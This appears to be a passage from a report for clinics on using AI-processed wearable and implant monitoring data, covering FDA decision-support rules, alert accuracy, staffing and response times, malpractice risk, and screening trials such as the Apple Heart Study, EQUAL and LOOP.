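The FDA also revised its guidance on software that helps clinicians with diagnosis, prevention or treatment. It issued the new version on January 6 and a minor correction on January 29. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. The software has to meet four conditions:

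- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Most software that interprets wearable data fails the first condition because the FDA regards repeated measurements as a pattern. For example, the readings from a continuous glucose sensor are a pattern, while a single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. The agency accepts that there is a continuum between the two.

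| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease, using age and average daily steps | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
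| Detects atrial fibrillation in a tracing from an FDA-cleared monitor | Device |
| Checks glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes and notifies the clinician of possible lows | Device |
| Predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily pulse, oxygen and blood pressure | Device |

The most discussed change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software a device but no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide what is "clinically appropriate".

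The FDA's 2026 revision changed very little for alerts based on continuous readings. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, reports that the FDA also removed a discussion of automation and time pressure, and concludes that more software will escape regulation. That conclusion goes too far for home monitoring. The FDA dropped those factors from its account of what counts as a recommendation, but it still considers them when deciding whether a clinician can review the software's reasoning, a test that software for urgent decisions still fails.

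It might matter more for tools that use occasional readings. Software that looks at a few home cuff readings and suggests one medication change could be among the tools the FDA now does not actively regulate, provided the decision is not urgent.

The regulatory position may change again. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued both documents without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. According to GAO, the office of Senator Bill Cassidy argued in a February 2026 report that Congress had already removed many decision-support tools from the FDA's control. Neither guidance document is binding, so a clinic should check a product's status again when renewing the contract.

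### Checking each software function

Software that detects atrial fibrillation from a monitor's tracing is a device function in its own right, even when the monitor already has FDA clearance. A dashboard vendor who advertises "FDA-cleared sensors" therefore hasn't told the clinic whether the software that generates the alerts is cleared.

A function can also be called a "device" without FDA review, because the word means only that the FDA has authority over it. For each function it plans to use, the clinic should ask for the FDA authorization or the reason the function is exempt, and compare any authorized use with its own plans.

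An AI summary may combine functions with different regulatory status. Software that only displays readings is not decision support, but writing a sentence that interprets a week of glucose readings involves analyzing a pattern. Software that gives recommendations to patients, such as the AI assistants whose advice they bring to appointments, does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, although other FDA policies may leave it unregulated in practice.

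The FDA recommends that makers of exempt software describe the data it needs, how they developed and validated it, and what the studies found, including any groups in which it was untested or performed unevenly. A clinic can ask any vendor for the same information. In one FDA example, the maker of a mammogram tool discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The agency considers this inadequate, partly because the clinician cannot tell whether the maker tested the algorithm on separate patients. Software can perform much worse on new cases than on those it was trained on.

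### How often an alert is right

Vendors usually describe accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged. A clinician looking at an alert needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive alerts that are correct. It also depends on prevalence, the share of the monitored group that has the condition:

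Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 10,000 people wear a device that detects atrial fibrillation with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. These figures are illustrative.

| | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
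| Wearers without the condition | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| False alerts | 198 | 180 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90 of 288 (31%) | 900 of 1,080 (83%) |

The software is the same in both columns. The first group might be watch owners in a general practice, and the second older patients at a cardiology clinic. A vendor that tested the product on cardiology patients could truthfully advertise that 83% of its alerts were right, but most alerts would be wrong in a general practice that bought it.

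If the general practice prescribed a blood thinner after every alert, it would expose 198 people without atrial fibrillation to a risk of serious bleeding to treat 90 who had it. A doctor who prescribed one without an electrocardiogram would be hard to defend if one of the 198 bled. Even at the cardiology clinic, one alert in six would be false.

Ignoring the alert would also be hard to defend, because it raises a patient's chance of having the condition from 1% to 31%, and an electrocardiogram is quick and safe. Suppose the practice gives all 288 patients a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 81 of the patients who have the condition and 4 of those who don't, so about 95% of the patients with two positive results would have the condition. Another reading from the same watch would help less, because whatever caused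 the first error could cause it again.

Sometimes it makes sense to treat a patient before confirming an alert. If a glucose sensor warns of dangerously low blood sugar and the patient is confused but can swallow, giving sugar does little harm if the alert is false, while waiting could do great harm if it is true. The case for confirming first is stronger when the alert is less certain or the treatment more dangerous.

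A clinic should also ask what period the specificity figure covers. If a device has 98% specificity per day, 10,000 healthy wearers will generate 200 false alerts daily. In *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) discuss a study in which software that analyzes electrocardiogram recordings produced 12 false positives per 1,000 recording days, against 5 for human technicians. They estimate that over a week of monitoring, about 8% of patients would have a false positive with the software and 3% with the technicians. However, the software's risk of false negatives was 14 times lower. Johnson also led that study, so this is not an outside assessment.

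### The Apple Heart Study

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of watch alerts, but it is now several years old. Apple funded the study (Physician's Weekly, 2019), which used an iPhone app to enroll people who reported that they did not have atrial fibrillation. If the watch detected an irregular pulse, the participant had a remote consultation and received an electrocardiogram patch by mail to wear for up to seven days.

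The study enrolled 419,297 people and monitored them for a median of 117 days. According to the abstract, as quoted by WRAL TechWire, 2,161 participants (0.52%) "received notifications of irregular pulse". The review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 450 people returned patches with usable data and that 34% of those patches showed atrial fibrillation. When someone wearing a patch received another notification from the watch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at that moment in 84% of cases. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* gives a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 92% for that figure.

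A clinician should not assume that a first alert has an 84% chance of being right. The 84% comes from people whom the watch had already flagged once, so they were much more likely than other wearers to have atrial fibrillation. The 34% probably understates how often the first notification was correct, because atrial fibrillation can come and go, and a patch that arrives days after a correct notification may record a normal rhythm.

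Rowland and colleagues write in their malpractice review that the watch "falsely" notified 0.52% of participants. This is wrong, because 0.52% is the share that received any notification, correct or not. If the patch results were typical of everyone notified, at most two thirds of the notifications were false, or about 0.34% of participants. The actual figure would be lower, since some people's atrial fibrillation would have stopped before the patch arrived. A lawyer or expert who relied on the review would overstate the false alarms, and opposing counsel could show this from the watch study's abstract alone.

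### Newer evidence on accuracy

Johnson and colleagues compare the Apple study with two others.

| Study | Participants | Typical age | Received a notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 419,297 | Mean 41 | 0.5% |
| Fitbit | 455,699 | Median 47 | 1.0% |
| Huawei | 187,912 | Mean 35 | 0.23% |

All three groups were much younger than most patients with atrial fibrillation. Among participants aged 65 or over, the share notified was higher, at 3.1% in the Apple study and 3.6% in the Fitbit study. Only about a fifth of the people notified in those two studies returned a patch for analysis, and they may have differed from the rest.

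None of these studies measured how many cases the watches missed across all participants, but they probably missed quite a few. The algorithm in the Apple study analyzed only one minute of pulse data every two hours, or every 15 minutes after it found an irregular rhythm. It sent a notification when five of six samples were irregular, which would take at least an hour and a quarter of continuous atrial fibrillation. In the Fitbit study, only 67.6% of the patients whose patches showed atrial fibrillation received a notification while it was happening. Johnson and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support using a watch to rule out the condition. A doctor who tells a patient with palpitations not to worry because the watch has found nothing would be going against that evidence.

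Johnson and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis in which smartwatches with light sensors had 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, although results varied widely with signal quality and other factors. Even with that accuracy, only about 25% of alerts would be correct in a group where 1% of people have the condition.

Even when an alert is correct, the clinician must still decide whether to treat. In these studies, many of the people found to have atrial fibrillation were so young and at such low risk of stroke that a blood thinner would not have helped them. No prospective study had yet shown that treating atrial fibrillation found by a wearable improves patients' health.

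Alerts from other home devices may be much less reliable. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* followed up 86 people, with an average age of about 50, who had contacted researchers about an irregular heart rate notification, mostly from a home blood pressure cuff. Medical records showed atrial fibrillation in five (6%). The records could have missed some cases, but the gap between 6% and 84% is a good reason not to apply one product's published accuracy to another.

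### Errors from merging data

Accuracy studies usually test one device at a time, while many clinics buy software that merges data from several. Merging can create errors that none of the devices made. A husband and wife may share a blood pressure cuff, and her readings may end up in his record. A glucose value of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per liter, the unit used in many countries, but would be an emergency in milligrams per deciliter, the unit used in the United States. If software misreads a time zone, a fast pulse from an afternoon run may appear to have happened during sleep. Software that uses a language model to write summaries can also add mistakes.

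Missing data are hard to notice. An average of 4,000 steps a day means little if the patient wore the watch on only nine days of the month. In the FDA's example of software for chronic lung disease, the clinician can see how many days of step data are missing. Before buying software, a clinic can test how it handles missing and faulty data by loading a few invented records with a duplicate reading, a missing week and a wrong unit, and checking what it displays.

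Merging measurements can also increase false alerts. Suppose a dashboard raises an alert whenever any one of five measurements looks abnormal, and each has 98% specificity. If their errors are independent, about 9.6% of healthy patients will trigger a false alert, compared with 2% for a single measurement. Requiring two abnormal measurements would reduce false alerts but miss more patients who are ill. The vendor should be able to explain which rule the software uses and provide accuracy figures for the combined alert.

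### Updates, declining accuracy and recalls

A device's software may change after a clinic tests it. GAO explains that the FDA can authorize a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. This lets manufacturers fix problems quickly, but the clinic may not know that an alert threshold has changed. The clinic should ask for notice before each update, with the new version number, a description of the change and any new test results. It should also record when it started using each version, because a lawsuit may depend on which one produced an alert.

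Accuracy can also decline when nobody changes the software. The FDA has stressed in draft guidance that makers should monitor AI in medical devices, but people in the field told GAO that such monitoring is not yet widespread. The FDA's own monitoring is limited, and as of July 2025 it had no plans to add digital health products to its active surveillance system.

A clinic can partly check the software's accuracy itself by comparing a sample of alerts with confirmatory tests every few months. If a smaller share of alerts are correct, the software may have become less accurate, or the clinic may have enrolled healthier patients. In the illustrative example, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% cut the share of correct alerts from 83% to 31% with no change in the software. The clinic should also test some patients who had no alerts, because a sample of alerts cannot reveal missed cases.

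FDA review does not guarantee that a device will keep working correctly. In 2026, a manufacturer recalled glucose sensors for falsely low readings, and those sensors were medical devices, not wellness products. GAO cites reports of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. These reports do not prove that the sensors caused every injury, and they cannot show how common the fault was without the number of sensors in use.

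A falsely low glucose reading is dangerous because the correct response to a real low is to eat sugar or take less insulin, and either can further raise glucose that is already high. Software that analyzes the readings would repeat the error, and a clinician who saw only the summary would have little reason to doubt it. A finger-prick test could reveal the error, particularly when the patient's symptoms do not match the sensor reading.

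A clinic can act on a recall only if someone there receives the notices and it has a list of which patients use which model. Patients who bought their own sensors may not be on that list, so staff should also ask about sensors at appointments.

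## Setting up the review of incoming data

After a clinic has chosen its devices, it has to make sure that someone reads the data they send. The most detailed advice comes from clinics that follow patients with implanted heart devices, such as pacemakers, defibrillators and loop recorders, which record the heart's rhythm but do not treat it. In May 2023 the Heart Rhythm Society and partner societies from Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America published a consensus statement on running such clinics, with Ferrick as lead author. Its procedures would also suit a blood pressure or glucose program, but its staffing figures and response times come from experience with implants and may not fit other devices.

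### The steps of a review system

A clinician, not the vendor, should decide which readings trigger an alert. Ferrick and colleagues recommend basing the threshold on the reason for monitoring. If a loop recorder detects more than six minutes of atrial fibrillation in a patient who has had an unexplained stroke, they class it as a "red" alert, which needs urgent review. In other patients, the same episode is a less urgent "yellow" alert. The clinic should record who set each threshold and why, since a patient's lawyer may ask about it years later.

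Staff then sort the alerts by urgency. In the statement, a single defibrillator shock is a yellow alert and multiple shocks are a red one, because the patient may be getting worse or the shocks may not be working. Software can do the initial sorting, but it usually has no access to symptoms, so staff should move a patient up the list if she has also phoned about fainting.

Each day's alerts need a named reviewer. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society recommends making one person responsible for alerts (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026, *Expert Consensus Statement*). That person also needs a deputy who has a working login and knows which days to cover. The clinic in the invented stroke case had no such deputy.

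The clinic should also find out whether anyone outside it is reading the data. *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, a survey from Australia and New Zealand, cites industry sources who say that manufacturers support more than 55% of monitoring accounts. Ferrick and colleagues say that manufacturers' representatives may train clinic staff but should not sort patient data for them. A clinic with manufacturer support needs to know whether the company's staff read alerts or only keep the connection working.

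The policy should state how soon the reviewer must open each kind of alert, and when that period begins. Many implants send data only once a day, so an alert may arrive almost a day after the event that triggered it.

The reviewer also needs to know which findings to pass on, to whom, and what to do if that person does not answer. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes a Helsinki hospital where nurses refer every alert about a defibrillator's treatment to a heart rhythm specialist. They evaluated about half of all alerts and consulted a specialist on a quarter of those. With loop recorders, staff should look at the tracing before they act, because studies that Ferrick and colleagues cite found false detections of atrial fibrillation in 46% to 86% of patients.

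Someone then has to reach the patient. A voicemail does not prove that the patient got the message, so the policy should state how many times staff will call, whom they will try next, and when they will ask the emergency services to check on the patient.

Staff should close an alert only when the record shows what it was, who assessed it, what they decided and whether the patient knows. Software that marks an alert as "done" once someone has viewed it can hide unfinished work. Watanabe and colleagues also recommend a monthly note when the data show nothing significant. In a lawsuit, such a note would help show that someone had reviewed the data.

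Finally, staff need a regular list of patients whose devices have stopped transmitting, because a dashboard that displays only alerts shows no difference between a disconnected patient and a healthy one. *Optimising remote monitoring for cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Ahmad, Straw and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 115 UK specialists and recommends contacting the patient after the first lapse and, if appropriate, arranging a clinic appointment after the second. Staff should also confirm that each patient's first transmission has arrived, since Ferrick and colleagues report that up to half of patients fail to activate their receivers.

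### How quickly clinics should respond

Ferrick and colleagues consider it reasonable for clinics to review and react to high-priority alerts within one business day. Guideline Central's *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic* (2023), which lists the statement's recommendations, rates this one as moderate in strength and based on expert opinion, the lowest grade of evidence. Ferrick and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "timely" is unclear, because no study has directly compared how patients fare with faster and slower responses to critical alerts. Nor has anyone investigated whether responding outside working hours helps. The best support for the target comes from an Italian registry, in which reviewing transmissions within one business day worked well without overwhelming the staff.

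In *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement* (2023), Varma, who co-wrote the statement, notes that many of its new recommendations rest on its authors' experience rather than formal studies.

British and Japanese specialists have since chosen different targets. The table assumes that an urgent alert arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and that the US and Japanese clinics close for the weekend.

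| Guidance | Target for urgent alerts | Latest time for review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrick and colleagues, 2023 | One business day | Monday | Expert opinion |
| Ahmad and colleagues, UK, 2024 | 24 hours, seven days a week | Saturday, 6 p.m. | Survey of specialists |
| Watanabe and colleagues, Japan, 2026 | Two days, not counting days when the clinic is closed | Tuesday | Expert opinion |

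The differences seem to reflect what clinics can staff more than what patients need. Ferrick and colleagues observe that most device clinics cannot respond around the clock. In the UK survey, a seven-day service received only moderate agreement. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some of their recommendations may seem aspirational.

The 2023 statement would help a US clinic facing a claim over a Friday evening alert. In a court that followed Section 6 of the restatement, the clinic's compliance might be sufficient evidence of proper care on that point. The patient's expert could cite the British target, though it comes from a survey about a different health system. The statement would be less helpful to a nurse who opened a red alert at nine on Monday morning and left it until four, because it calls for a reaction as well as a review, and some findings need action within minutes.

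Both the US and the Japanese guidance also recommend telling patients that monitoring does not replace emergency services. A clinic that omits this warning weakens its argument that it was reasonable to leave data unreviewed over a weekend.

### How many staff the work needs

As an illustration, suppose a clinic monitors 500 patients, and each triggers an average of one alert every ten days. The clinic then receives an average of 50 alerts a day. If each takes three minutes to review, the reviewer needs 2.5 hours a day.

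If nobody works at the weekend, 100 alerts are waiting on Monday morning, which is five hours of work. Monday's alerts add 2.5 hours, for a total of 7.5, so one person would do almost nothing else that day. After a three-day weekend, the total is ten hours.

The clinic receives 350 alerts each week, which take 17.5 hours to review, or 3.5 hours per weekday. If a manager budgets only 2.5 hours per weekday because each day's alerts take that long, the clinic falls another 100 alerts behind every week. With four hours per weekday, the reviewer catches up on Thursday. If the inbox lists the newest alerts first and the reviewer works from the top, some of Saturday's alerts will wait until then. Sorting by urgency prevents this delay for the red alerts.

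Three minutes allows little more than a first look. Seiler, Biundo and colleagues timed the work for a week at each of 11 US and European device clinics (*Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, 2021). The 2023 statement, which draws on this research, reports that staff spent an average of 11.5 minutes on each remote transmission at clinics with management software and 13.6 minutes at those without it. At 11.5 minutes each, the 350 weekly alerts would take 67 hours.

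Much of the extra time goes to tasks that a manager may not see. *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation*, an Australian interview study, lists checking each alert's accuracy, reading the patient's history and medications, contacting the patient and writing a report. Physiologists in that study said that some alerts did not get timely attention because their clinics had too few staff.

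Ferrick and colleagues recommend at least three full-time staff, clinical and administrative, per 1,000 patients with implants. From measured working times, they calculated a need for 1.61 full-time staff in the United States for remote and in-person care combined. The figure rose to 2.3 when they assumed that 30% of the patients had loop recorders, which generate more work. They then made a judgment to round up to three to allow for other monitoring tasks, staff leave and possible weekend work. They call the recommendation "reasonable" based on limited data.

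That ratio would give the clinic in the example 1.5 staff, or 60 hours a week, which is less than the 67 hours it needs for alerts alone. The ratio falls short because implants produce far fewer alerts than the example assumes. The Helsinki hospital averaged 0.05 alerts per device per month. At that rate, 500 patients would generate 25 alerts a month, compared with 1,500 in the example. Helsinki managed 3,732 patients with three and a half full-time nurses and half a specialist's working day, although its figures exclude loop recorders. A clinic planning to monitor blood pressure or glucose should therefore measure its own alert rate in a small pilot before deciding how many patients to enroll.

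Many device clinic staff say their clinics are already understaffed. *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Allred, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) reports survey responses from 471 device clinic staff in 44 countries, most of them in the United States. Among those who answered each question, 42% said staffing was insufficient and 29% said their clinic tracked its performance, usually by counting patients and transmissions instead of measuring quality. These percentages are rough because respondents chose to take part and some authors work for the device maker Medtronic.

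Understaffing is a weak excuse for a clinic that keeps enrolling patients. The restatement lets a jury consider the resources available, but a patient's lawyer would point out that the clinic chose how many people to monitor. In the same survey, 71% of respondents knew of the 2023 statement, which makes it harder for a device clinic to claim that the statement's advice was obscure.

### Alert overload and the choice of threshold

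Most alerts need no action, and a reviewer who has opened many unimportant ones may skim the next. Ferrick and colleagues cite a study of monitored patients in which the rate of abnormal events was 66.7% and the rate of critical events was 4.1%. They recommend reprogramming alerts that no longer lead to action, such as repeated notices of atrial fibrillation in a patient whose doctors already know about it.

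Sane and colleagues tested this approach throughout 2023. Their staff judged 57% of alerts clinically irrelevant and switched off the settings that produced them. Between January and December, the alert rate fell by 44%, from 0.07 to 0.04 per device per month. During the year, 173 monitored patients died, and the researchers linked none of the deaths to a changed setting.

The results are encouraging, but they come from one hospital over one year, with no comparison group, and the researchers say that long-term safety remains unproven. Reviewing past alerts also cannot reveal events that a disabled alert would have caught. The hospital's scheduled transmissions provide a partial check, because staff reviewed each patient's stored data at least once a year. About 11% of those reviews led to some action, and that share did not change significantly as the number of alerts fell.

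The Helsinki study also shows the drawback of raising a threshold. The researchers counted episodes of rapid rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, often atrial fibrillation, recorded by one manufacturer's implants. The table is a simplification because it counts each episode as a separate alert that takes three minutes to review.

| Alert only if the episode lasts longer than | Episodes | Review time | Episodes with no alert |
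|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1,329 | 66 hours | 0 |
| 1 hour | 810 | 41 hours | 519 |
| 6 hours | 439 | 22 hours | 890 |
| 24 hours | 175 | 9 hours | 1,154 |

Raising the threshold from six minutes to six hours saves 44 hours of work and leaves 890 episodes without an alert. Helsinki used six hours for most patients, and turned the alert off for those with known atrial fibrillation who already took a blood thinner. The shorter episodes remained in the system for the annual review, so one might go unnoticed for many months.

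The medical importance of that delay is disputed. Watanabe and colleagues describe a trial in patients whose episodes lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. The blood thinner apixaban cut the rate of strokes and other clots by 37% compared with aspirin, but caused more major bleeding. In a similar trial, edoxaban also increased bleeding and did not significantly reduce a combined measure of strokes, other clots and cardiovascular deaths. Competent experts could therefore disagree about a clinic that never saw a two-hour episode. The clinic would be in a better position if it had recorded why it chose its threshold and used a lower one for patients with an unexplained stroke, as the 2023 statement advises for loop recorders.

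### Consumer wearables

No professional body appears to have set a response time for data from consumer wearables. Varma, Cygankiewicz and colleagues (2021) found in *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* that there was little provision for professionals to review such data and that care pathways were often poorly defined. They also warned that results from implants might not apply to wearables, since everyone with an implant is already a heart patient and many people with a watch are not.

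Five years later, in *How to use patient wearable data in cardiology visits*, the cardiologist Patel (2026) calls for a professional society to define when a signal from a wearable warrants action. Meanwhile, Patel tells patients to call if their resting heart rate has risen by more than five beats a minute for over two weeks without an obvious explanation, or if an atrial fibrillation alert persists or recurs.

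A rule like this lets patients know what to do and limits what the clinic has to read. The numbers reflect one doctor's practice, which Patel supports with a single patient's story. A clinic that adopted them would also need instructions for fainting, chest pain or signs of a stroke. In *Here's how to make the most of patients' wearable data*, an article for the American Medical Association, Henry similarly advises doctors to tell patients which alerts will prompt action and to record consistently how wearable data influenced their decisions.

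Without an agreed standard, jurors might give considerable weight to the clinic's own policy, as the only document with a specific deadline in it.

### When a clinic breaks its own policy

American courts often let a patient use a clinic's written policy as evidence, but they generally do not treat a breach of the policy as negligence in itself. A clinic may adopt a policy stricter than the standard of care, and automatic liability would discourage it from adopting one.

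Suppose a clinic's policy requires staff to review red alerts within four hours, and a nurse opens one after 20 hours. The clinic's expert can testify that competent device clinics take up to one business day. But the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the clinic thought four hours was appropriate, and ask why it now defends a longer wait. The argument is stronger if the clinic told the patient about the four-hour limit and she relied on it.

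Following a poor policy does not protect a clinic. If a clinic reviews red alerts once a month, as its manual requires, an expert can still testify that no competent clinic would wait that long.

A clinic should promise only deadlines that its staff can meet on their busiest days. The review *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* advises each center to set its protocols according to local resources. In the staffing example, a lone reviewer with 7.5 hours of work on Monday would miss a four-hour deadline every week. The clinic should keep dated copies of old policies, and staff should record the reason whenever they miss a deadline. Repeated misses are a reason to add staff or enroll fewer patients, and a clinic that knew of them and did nothing would be hard to defend.

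### Three failures and their early signs

In the event-monitor case that the American College of Cardiology published, a recording of dangerous rhythms went unread for weeks. The early sign was the missing cardiologist's signature on the report, which a daily list of unsigned reports would have shown. The article recommends signed agreements that require monitor vendors to report "red alert" rhythms to the practice immediately, and a check every three months that the arrangement works.

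An even earlier sign came from a heart ultrasound, which the cardiologist read after the patient had gone home. It showed that the main pumping chamber was ejecting only 25% to 29% of its blood with each beat. The cardiologist planned to discuss this at the next appointment but did not document the plan, so the staff who rebooked the missed appointment may not have known it was urgent. The article recommends that a clinician review every missed appointment that the patient does not immediately rebook. Practices could also have staff read patients only wording that the reviewing clinician has approved, to help prevent errors like the mistaken voicemail about the monitor.

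A clinician can read the data promptly and still do too little about it. *Sudden Cardiac Death Brings $1 Million Settlement* (Cappiello, 2020) describes a 71-year-old woman who wore a Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder, for 24 hours. At 1:30 p.m. on June 1, 2016, the day after the recording began, her physician reviewed the results with her. He noted polymorphic ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can cause sudden death. He recommended a pacemaker and a drug, planned to refer her to a specialist and see her again within two weeks, and let her go home. Her husband found her without a pulse at 4:08 p.m.

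The physician had met every response-time target in the professional guidance. The early sign was a routine plan for a life-threatening finding. A clinic could guard against this by requiring a second clinician to agree before anyone closes a red alert without same-day emergency care. Cappiello represented the family, so the account gives mainly their side. The physician maintained that the death was not preventable, and a settlement does not prove that he was negligent or that he caused the death.

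An implant with a dead battery may not send the clinic an alert. *Remote monitoring doesn't always detect catastrophic pacemaker failure* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports on two patients with recalled St. Jude pacemakers, made by Abbott. A manufacturing fault let moisture into some of these devices. Both patients' batteries failed abruptly, and their pacemakers stopped pacing. The monitoring system should have alerted the clinic within 24 hours of a battery running low, but the dead pacemakers could not transmit. Both patients developed symptoms and needed urgent replacements.

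The early sign in such a case is a missed transmission, which a clinic will notice only if it checks often enough. One of the two batteries failed sometime between July 1 and July 10. The Helsinki hospital's system would have missed a gap of that length, because it raised an alert only after three weeks without a transmission. Flagging every missed day would produce many false alarms, because patients travel and unplug their transmitters. A reasonable compromise is to allow only a short gap for patients whose hearts depend on the pacemaker and a longer one for everyone else.

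Even a daily check could come too late for a patient who depends on pacing, because the pacing stops when the battery dies. Abbott put the failure rate at 0.01%, or roughly 34 of about 335,000 devices. The doctors who reported the two cases suspected there were more, because the two occurred close together in time and place, though that could be chance. They advised considering preventive replacement for some patients. Abbott later developed software that tracks the battery more closely, which may make replacement unnecessary for many of them. A clinic that receives a recall notice like this one should identify which of its patients depend on pacing, decide with each of them whether to replace the device, and tell them to seek emergency care if they faint, even if the monitor has sent no alert.

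## How AI-processed home data change clinical decisions

Monitoring may detect more disease, lead to more tests and prescriptions, or get clinicians to act sooner, but none of these guarantees fewer strokes, hospital stays or deaths. Suppose a watch detects atrial fibrillation in a 76-year-old woman, and her doctor prescribes a blood thinner two days later. If she was never going to have a stroke, the drug raises her risk of bleeding without benefiting her.

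A study that measures one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. This matters in a malpractice case because a patient who blames an unread alert must prove that acting on it would have helped her, not just that the clinic would have known about her condition sooner.

### Smartwatch screening for atrial fibrillation

The best-known studies of watch alerts cannot show whether the alerts help patients. The review *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* classifies the Apple and Huawei studies as "single-arm", meaning they had no comparison group. They can show how often an alert is right, but not how many of the same people would have been diagnosed anyway.

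The EQUAL trial, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026), randomized 437 patients at two Dutch centers. The patients were at least 65, with a median age of 75, and had a raised risk of stroke. For six months, 219 of them wore an Apple Watch and 218 had standard care. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, the watch group recorded a 30-second electrocardiogram whenever they had symptoms or the watch notified them of an irregular pulse. Two cardiac nurses reviewed the tracings within 24 hours and took suspicious ones to a cardiologist.

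Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 21 patients with watches (9.6%) and five without (2.3%). The difference of 7.3 percentage points means one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened, with a confidence interval of about 9 to 34. All the episodes in the group without watches caused symptoms, but more than half of those in the watch group did not.

The watches also created work. Patients sent a median of 21 tracings each, or very roughly 4,600 in all, which is about 220 for every new diagnosis. Reviewers initially labeled at least one tracing as atrial fibrillation in 37 patients, but 17 of those patients turned out not to have it. The watches did not replace standard rhythm monitoring, which 27.4% of the watch group had, compared with 22.9% of the others.

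Every patient with a diagnosis started a blood thinner, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug helped them. Each group had two major cardiovascular events: one stroke and one cardiovascular death in the watch group, and two heart attacks in the comparison group. The watches led to about 16 extra people taking a blood thinner, too few for the trial to detect a benefit. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary on the trial, notes that doctors typically recommend the drug once the yearly risk of stroke reaches 2%. At that risk, 16 untreated people would have an average of roughly 0.16 strokes in six months, and a drug that prevented two thirds of strokes would prevent about 0.1.

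In eBRAVE-AF, a 2022 German trial, a smartphone pulse app roughly doubled the main outcome, new atrial fibrillation that a doctor treated with a blood thinner, from 0.63% to 1.33% of participants. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* is too generous in calling it the first randomized trial to demonstrate the "clinical benefit" of digital screening. The trial showed more diagnoses and more prescriptions, and a patient's lawyer would be wrong to cite it as proof that screening prevents strokes.

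Heartline, a much larger trial, was designed to measure patients' health as well. *The Heartline Experience* reports that the trial enrolled 34,244 people aged 65 or over in the United States and assigned three to the watch group for every one in the control group. The trial's main results were due at a cardiology conference in March 2026, and an expert who testifies about watches needs to know them.

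The Find-AF 2 Watch study tested two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke. The watches could detect atrial fibrillation, but their sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch (Uhe, 2026, *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*). If a stroke patient took the watch off every night to charge it, the lack of a detection is therefore weak evidence that the patient had no atrial fibrillation. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a randomized trial of a home blood pressure cuff that also detects atrial fibrillation. The aim is to shorten the time to diagnosis, so success alone would not show that patients had fewer strokes.

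### What implanted monitors and patches found

The Danish LOOP trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2021, tested whether detecting more heart rhythm problems reduces strokes. It used implanted monitors, which suit this question because they record the heart's rhythm all day for years. The trial enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke, and a quarter of them received a monitor. Researchers followed all participants for a median of just over five years.

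| Outcome in LOOP | Implanted monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Blood thinner started | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The monitors detected far more atrial fibrillation and more than doubled the use of blood thinners. The difference in strokes and clots was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase. The trial therefore did not prove a benefit, though a worthwhile one remains possible.

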